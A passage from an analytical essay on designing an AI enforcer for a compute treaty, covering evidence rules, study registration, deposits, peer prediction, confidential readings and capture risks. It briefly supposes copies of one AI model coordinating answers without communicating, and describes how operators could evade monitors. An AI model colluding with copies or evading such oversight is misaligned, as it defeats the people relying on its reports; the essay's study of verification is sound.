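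Satellites helped researchers detect the gaming in several of these cases because the people who influenced the ground stations did not control the satellites. An enforcer could copy this by having separate organisations run its power meters, thermal cameras and chip monitors, and investigating whenever the three disagreed. This would fail if one contractor had built all three. Diella had a similar overlap, since the agency that built it also managed the state's databases. The approach also requires a second instrument good enough to reveal a discrepancy. Satellites measure pollution much less precisely than ground stations do, so they are better at exposing a pattern across many cities than a single false reading.

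### The costs of surveillance

In pollution control, gathering this evidence seems worth the money. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new audits in Gujarat cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' cleanup spending, and produced $7,300 in benefits. Continuous monitoring can also cost less than one might expect. According to 1993 government figures cited by Zou, an American particle monitor cost $21,000 a year if it ran one day in six and $41,000 if it ran every day, so six times as many readings cost about twice as much. China expected to spend over 2 billion yuan on its new monitoring system, mostly on equipment for pollutants it had not measured before.

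An enforcer of AI rules would have to pay for many more inspectors per site, but confidentiality would probably be the greater obstacle. A sensor that can distinguish training from ordinary use may also reveal what a company's customers are doing or how its models work. Scher and colleagues admit that verification under their draft could leak sensitive information. They also say the agreement would create some routes to authoritarian abuse, although they think the present course is riskier. If a system reported what every large computer was doing, a state could use it to find dissidents as well as banned training runs.

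An AI enforcer might protect operators' secrets better than human inspectors could, because it could examine an operator's records, reach a verdict and delete them without any person seeing them. But both great powers would have to be convinced that nobody could copy the records before it deleted them, and a system that regularly handled the secrets of every AI company would be a very attractive target for spies.

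### When a biased expert does better

One argument against an enforcer doing all its own research is that companies know their own equipment better than any regulator, and often employ most of the people who understand it. China's central government hired outside firms to run its monitoring stations because it did not have enough professional staff. An enforcer made of AI systems would have plenty of analysts, but it might still lack experience with a new chip that only the manufacturer had tested.

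Advice from such insiders can be better than independent research, even if the insiders are biased and no more skilled at research. *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani, 2016) proves this by adding the cost of research to Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. In the resulting model, the decision maker can get a biased expert to do more research than the decision maker would choose to pay for.

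Suppose again that a facility's danger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the enforcer wants the restriction to match it. Anyone can run tests that each come back positive with a probability equal to the danger. A test is worth its cost only if it lowers the average squared error by at least 0.005. An enforcer that pays for its own tests would stop after four, because a fifth would lower the error by less than that. Those four tests remove 67 per cent of its uncertainty.

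Suppose instead that an expert pays for the tests and wants each restriction to be 0.03 looser than the enforcer does. The enforcer can see how many tests the expert ran but not the results, and it ignores the expert unless there are exactly 14. Without the expert's report, the enforcer has to set every restriction at 0.5. The expert would find that slightly worse than paying for 14 tests, so it runs them. Its bias is so small that misreporting even one result would move the restriction further than it wants, so it reports them all honestly. The enforcer removes 88 per cent of its uncertainty without paying for any tests.

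American courts use a similar threat. Federal rules require an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts or data. Argenziano and colleagues note that a judge who finds the testimony inadequate will typically disqualify the expert rather than allow limited testimony. They also find that an expert may do extra research even when the decision maker cannot see how much the expert has done, but only under stricter conditions.

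The result depends on the expert having almost the same aims as the enforcer. If the expert's bias is 0.1, as the rival's was in the earlier cheap-talk example, it will no longer report every result of a long series of tests. Its advice can then remove at most 64 per cent of the enforcer's uncertainty, slightly less than the enforcer's own four tests would. A chip engineer who has no connection to the facility and thinks the rules are a little too strict might have aims close enough to the enforcer's to be a very useful adviser, but the facility's operator would not.

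## Fixed rules for requesting and weighing evidence

The expert in the last example ran 14 tests because the enforcer would have ignored any other number. An enforcer can therefore influence what evidence people produce by announcing a rule for how it will respond. Economists call it commitment when the enforcer binds itself to such a rule in advance, even where breaking it would later look better. Human officials find this hard because somebody can always press them for an exception. An AI enforcer with rules that nobody can change might be unusually good at it.

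### Registering studies and submitting every result

Selective sharing and biased production both depend on the reader not knowing how many studies there were. The enforcer could counter them by ignoring any study unless its sponsor registered the method beforehand and submitted the result, whatever it was.

American drug companies already face a rule like this. They must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in an application, say in advance how they will analyse it, and hand over the raw data. Doctors mostly see what journals publish. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the two records for 12 antidepressants:

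| The FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the trials published in journals, 94 per cent appeared positive, but the FDA judged only 51 per cent of all the trials positive. The drugs' average effect was 32 per cent larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. A suspicious doctor could have used a register to find that 23 trials were missing, but would have needed the original plans to find the 11 whose articles emphasised a favourable result other than the planned one. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held trials back or journals had rejected them. They also studied only drugs that the FDA approved, so their comparison does not show how often full submission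 leads the agency to reject a drug.

In a follow-up of the same name, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 47 per cent of the negative trials, up from 11 per cent, and exaggerated the drugs' effect by about half as much as before. But all five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone, remained unpublished.

A separate American law requires many sponsors to post results on a public website, usually within a year. The FDA (2026) found no results there for 29.6 per cent of the trials that very probably fall under this law, and sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, but its records show no such fine in the past five years, according to Al-Faruque's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (2026). In Europe, sponsors of the first 234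 trials due under newer rules reported 116 fully and on time and 20 late, and had not fully reported the other 98, according to the campaign group TranspariMED. Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that some of the posted summaries left out the number of participants or the main outcome.

Many of these sponsors may have nothing to hide. Lawyers told Al-Faruque that some don't know about the duty or forget the deadline. Reminders seem to help. CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back* describes a steep rise in European reporting after regulators began emailing researchers, before the regulators could fine anyone.

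The two American duties probably differ in effect because the FDA can refuse to license a drug if the company hides a trial from its reviewers, whereas a company that posts nothing on the website has mostly risked a letter. The enforcer could similarly ignore all of a sponsor's studies until the sponsor submits the missing one. That would hurt a rival that needs the enforcer to act, but not an operator whose facility stays open unless the enforcer acts.

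A sponsor could also run a cheap study in secret, then register and repeat it only if the result was favourable. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* examines another way around publication, in which a company reports a negative trial only in combination with others. Requiring sponsors to submit every result also leaves them free to choose the test. The rival's test that flags three in seven lawful facilities would still be allowed, because the rival would register it and report every result.

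### A duty to keep records

Registration cannot recover a measurement that nobody took. If operators had to keep logs by law, few lawful operators could say they had none, so an operator in breach would need another excuse for not producing any, such as a broken recorder.

Wagner (2016), in *Holding Tight to the Reigns in Harnessing Industry Influence*, describes how an American clean-air programme deals with this excuse. When a power plant's own monitor fails, the Environmental Protection Agency assumes that emissions stay close to the worst possible until the monitor works again. The plant therefore has a reason to repair it quickly, unlike the local agencies that can miss a quarter of their air readings without penalty.

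The same assumption could be very harsh on a computing facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100 chips would reach the draft treaty's limit in about three days, so a three-day gap in the logs would put a lawful facility of that size in breach. A rival could cause such a gap by sabotaging the recorder. The enforcer would do better to require two recorders from different makers and treat the loss of both as grounds for an immediate inspection. It would also have to specify what the logs must contain, or operators could comply by keeping uninformative records.

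### The burden of proof

In American enforcement cases, the government usually has to prove the violation, so a company gains by keeping quiet until the evidence against it is strong. Wagner discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Laurence Tai to start from a position unfavourable to industry, so that companies have a reason to produce information. Under this approach, the AI enforcer would presume a breach until the operator showed otherwise.

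Wagner sees several ways this could fail. Companies might lobby politicians or sue instead of informing the agency. Some facts are impossible to establish, and an honest company would then lose for lack of evidence that nobody could have. The evidence companies do submit may be unreliable. One study of 12 regulations found that early cost estimates were at least double the true cost in 11 cases. A great power could also threaten to leave the agreement.

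A demanding standard can also improve the tests that parties commission. *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai, 2013) argues that a political leader may benefit from letting a more sceptical agency decide. If Congress approved drugs itself, a company could supply evidence just good enough to satisfy Congress, whereas the FDA might insist on stronger evidence.

Suppose the enforcer, whose usual threshold is 0.5, commits to acting on a rival's test only if the posterior reaches 0.95. The rival's best test then flags the 30 facilities in breach and only one or two lawful ones, rather than 30 lawful ones. The commitment must be credible, because a rival that expects the enforcer to shut facilities at 0.5 anyway will go back to the test that flags 30 lawful ones.

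The commitment does harm when good tests don't exist. If the best available test flags 10 lawful facilities along with the 30 in breach, a flagged facility has only a 0.75 probability of being in breach. An enforcer that must reach 0.95 before closing a facility would close none of them and miss all 30 breaches, whereas closing all 40 would stop those breaches but wrongly close 10 facilities. The enforcer's designers would therefore need to know how accurate a test could be before they fixed the standard, and the rival would have a reason to tell them that accurate tests were impossible.

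### Deposits for accusations

In the earlier example, a flat price for accusations deterred a small research group, which valued stopping a real breach at 4, from reporting it. A deposit that the enforcer returns if inspectors confirm the accusation burdens honest accusers less.

Suppose inspectors find proof at 80 per cent of facilities in breach and never at a lawful one, and that disrupting a lawful competitor with an inspection is worth 3 to the rival. A deposit slightly above 3 then deters the rival from making false accusations. If the research group is certain of a breach, it still reports it, because it expects to gain 3.2 and lose about 0.6.

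If the group is only 50 per cent sure, it expects to gain 1.6 and lose about 1.8, so it says nothing. The enforcer, with a prior of 0.3, would have wanted to hear from it. Penalties for mistaken reports therefore deter honest but uncertain reports as well as malicious ones. The enforcer could reserve heavy penalties for lies it can prove, such as forged documents, and exempt employees from deposits.

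An operator can turn the deposit against its accusers. The better it hides a breach, the more often honest accusers lose their money. A lawful operator could also behave suspiciously on purpose to bait a rival into making an accusation and forfeiting the deposit. A flat deposit would have the same problem as a flat price, so the amount would have to depend on the accuser's stake.

### Limits on volume and disclosure of funding

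A page limit on submissions would stop an operator from overwhelming the enforcer with material, but it would also give the operator an excuse to leave out incriminating logs. The limit should therefore apply to arguments but not to required records. Those records could be kept in a searchable archive from which the enforcer draws its own sample.

Even a limit on arguments can be too tight. The AI critics, for example, had 150 words, which was too few to explain a complicated error. A party could also get around the limit by paying ten organisations to submit one file each. The enforcer could instead charge for checking claims beyond a free allowance, so that an operator with 20,000 claims would pay a lot and a research group with 20 would pay nothing. This too would require the enforcer to know which organisations were acting for the same party.

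Requiring disclosure of funding addresses that problem. It also addresses the case of the laboratory whose silence was uninformative because nobody knew who was paying. But money can pass through a trade association or a foundation first, so the rule would have to require disclosure of the original source. Disclosure would not correct industrial selection, in which a company openly funds honest scientists whose methods happen to suit it. Knowing about a payment also doesn't ensure that the enforcer allows for it, since the models that rated sponsored products barely did. A rule could specify the consequence of a payment, for example that a study funded by a party counts only if an unconnected laboratory has repeated it.

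### When commitment helps and when it doesn't

In articles published in 2004 and 2006, the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied how a listener should judge a speaker who can prove only part of a case. They looked for rules that minimize the listener's mistakes, given that the speaker will say whatever persuades the listener.

Suppose a facility has five halls, each equally likely to have a clean or a suspicious log. The enforcer should allow the facility to open only if at least three logs are clean, but it has time to read only two, and the operator picks them. If it accepts any two clean logs, it wrongly opens every facility with exactly two, which is 10 of the 32 equally likely patterns. If it instead puts halls 1 to 3 in one group and halls 4 and 5 in another, and requires two clean logs from the same group, any facility with at least three clean logs can still comply.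 Only 4 of the 10 patterns with exactly two clean logs can, so the error rate falls from 31 to 12.5 per cent.

The enforcer never has a reason to break this rule, even though it rejects clean logs from halls 3 and 4 that are as genuine as those it accepts from halls 4 and 5. An operator that cannot produce a matching pair must have fewer than three clean logs, so refusing it is always correct. Glazer and Rubinstein proved in 2006 that the best rules for problems of this kind always have this property, so even an enforcer that cannot commit to a rule in advance could follow them. The enforcer should draw the groups at random after the logs are final, because an operator that knew them earlier could keep halls 4 and 5 clean and train in the other three.

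*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) identifies broader conditions under which committing to a rule in advance gains nothing. One party holds verifiable evidence and always wants a higher reward, while the other sets the reward and wants it to match the truth. Roughly, the result requires that the first party can pretend to have less evidence than it does, and that it tells the truth when it has nothing to gain by hiding it.

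The earlier example with logs at 60 per cent of facilities shows why promising leniency to operators that confess doesn't help the enforcer. Suppose it sets restrictions on a scale instead of choosing between open and shut. Without a promise, each silent facility gets a restriction of 0.52, the probability that it is in breach. Operators will therefore confess only if their restriction is then at most 0.52. If the enforcer lowered the restriction for facilities that were still silent, the other operators would stop confessing. The best it can promise is 0.52 for both groups, the same as without a promise.

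People may be more honest than the theory assumes. In an article also titled *Evidence Games*, Osun and Ozbay tested the theory in an experiment and found that commitment did change the outcome. Some people dislike lying enough to share bad evidence even when it is against their interest, and someone who can commit to a reward scheme can take advantage of this. The result gives some support to leniency for individual employees who come forward, but I would not expect it to hold for a government's lawyers.

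Hart and colleagues' result also assumes that the available evidence is fixed. Committing to rules in advance helps more when the rules change what evidence exists, as a duty to keep logs or a strict standard for commissioned tests would.

### Keeping the enforcer's own readings secret

A rival that knows what the enforcer has already found can commission a test just strong enough to tip the decision. Minaudier (2022) shows in *The Value of Confidential Policy Information* that a decision maker can draw out better evidence by hiding its own findings.

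Suppose the enforcer has a thermal reading that looks suspicious at 60 per cent of facilities in breach and 30 per cent of lawful ones. The probability of a breach is 0.46 after a suspicious reading and 0.20 after a normal one, so the reading alone never leads to closure. If the rival sees the readings, it designs one test for facilities with suspicious readings and another for those with normal readings, and again gets 60 facilities shut, 30 of them lawful. If it cannot see the readings, it has to use the same test everywhere. Its best choice is a test that convinces the enforcer even after a normal reading. That test flags all 30 facilities in breach but only about 17 lawful ones. Hiding the readings from the rival therefore prevents about 13 wrongful closures, even though a reading alone would not change any decision.

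The gain from hiding the reading can disappear when the enforcer has a better instrument. With the power meter from the facility example, the rival no longer tries to convince the enforcer everywhere, and the enforcer makes 20 errors whether or not it hides the reading. A less informative meter would help the enforcer. If the meter's software publicly discarded one flat reading in six at random, the rival would return to the more accurate kind of test, and the errors would fall to 12. Minaudier finds that making the instrument less informative helps only at intermediate levels of expertise. It also works only if the rival can see that the enforcer discards the readings, so the enforcer should publish the design of its investigation but hide the result.

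The public would want to see the readings as well as the design. Without them, outsiders could not tell whether the enforcer had followed its rules, and an innocent operator could not point out a faulty sensor.

The enforcer could resolve much of this conflict by delaying disclosure, because secrecy is useful only until the parties have committed to their tests. At the start, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its readings, which would reveal nothing but would expose any later change. Once both sides had submitted their evidence, it could release the readings and let the operator challenge them before closure. A leak before then would remove the benefit of secrecy, and Minaudier finds that making an investigation less informative is worthwhile only if the risk of leaks is fairly low.

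### Scoring reports against each other

Deposits and penalties require somebody to find out eventually who was right. Nobody will ever know the answer to some questions, such as how dangerous a model that was never trained would have been. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a method for such cases called peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's.

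Suppose two laboratories separately examine facilities of which 10 per cent are in breach, and each laboratory's finding is right 80 per cent of the time. Paying them only for agreeing would fail, because a laboratory that found something suspicious would still expect a 62 per cent chance that the other had found nothing, and so would report "clean" to match.

The solution is to pay more when both laboratories give the rarer answer. Suppose each laboratory earns 3 if both report "suspicious", 1 if both report "clean", and nothing if they differ. A laboratory with a suspicious finding can now expect to earn 1.15 by reporting it and 0.62 by hiding it. One with a clean finding can expect 0.78 by telling the truth and 0.65 by lying. If each expects the other to be honest, both do best by telling the truth, even though the enforcer never learns which facilities were in breach.

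Honest reports earn each laboratory 0.88 on average, but if the two collude and always report "suspicious", each earns 3. Later versions of the method subtract the amount of agreement between reports on different facilities, so giving the same answer every time earns nothing. But the laboratories could still agree to call every second facility on a list suspicious.

Peer prediction also assumes the reporters care mainly about the payment, so it could suit a panel of engineers with no stake in a facility, but a few thousand dollars would not make a rival state report honestly. Copies of one AI model would also be poor reporters, because they could coordinate on an answer without communicating.

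### Lobbying whoever runs the system

Someone has to write these rules, set the thresholds and decide which laboratories are independent. A party that cannot influence the enforcer has a strong incentive to influence that person instead. Fixed rules make this influence more valuable, because a favourable definition of "training run" would affect every later case. The enforcer's commitment to the rules would then harm everyone else, since an enforcer that cannot make exceptions cannot correct a bad rule.

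The people who process submissions would matter as much as those who write the rules. An official who decides which submissions are complete could reject an inconvenient one for a missing form, and the enforcer would never see it. Automatic receipts and a public list of rejected submissions would make this easier to detect.

Human reviewers could catch mistakes that every copy of the enforcer shares. But they could also take bribes, which the enforcer was supposed to rule out, and they make mistakes too. Suppose the enforcer is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and reviewers correct half of its errors but overturn one in twenty of its correct decisions. The error rate falls only to 9.5 per cent. Closures would also be appealed more often than missed breaches, because an operator will contest a closure, but there may be nobody who knows enough to complain about a missed breach. Limiting reviewers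 to ordering a fresh inspection would reduce the incentive to bribe them.

Several enforcers, each with its own staff and sources, would be harder to capture than one. Suppose an interested party has a 20 per cent chance of misleading each of three, independently:

| Rule for closing a facility | Chance that an operator in breach escapes | Chance that a rival gets a lawful facility shut |
|---|---|---|
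| All three must agree | 49% | 1% |
| Two must agree | 10% | 10% |
| Any one can close it | 1% | 49% |

A majority rule halves both risks, while the other two rules mostly lower one risk and raise the other. If all three enforcers read the same file, every figure in the table returns to 20 per cent. Building the enforcers with different software would therefore achieve little unless they also gathered evidence separately. Somebody would still have to choose the voting rule, and the operator and the rival would want different ones.

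Reversible measures reduce what anyone can gain from a captured decision. Suppose a week's halt costs a lawful operator a twentieth as much as closure, and an inspection during that week determines whether there is a violation. If the threshold for closure is a 0.5 probability of a violation, the threshold for a halt is about 0.05. The enforcer could then halt a facility on weak evidence and close it only if inspectors confirm a violation. But its prior of 0.3 already exceeds the threshold for a halt, so it would have grounds to halt every such facility without any evidence, and a rival could keep a competitor idle with repeated accusations. The rules would have to limit repeated halts and end each one automatically unless inspectors found a reason to extend it.

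Letting a facility keep running while its operator gathers evidence is riskier. The FDA approves some drugs and devices on condition that the company completes further studies. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many of those studies were behind schedule or overdue, but RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* reports that companies met such obligations for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them. A regulator can still withdraw a drug if a late study turns out badly, but an enforcer that allowed a training run to finish could not be sure of recovering every copy of the model.
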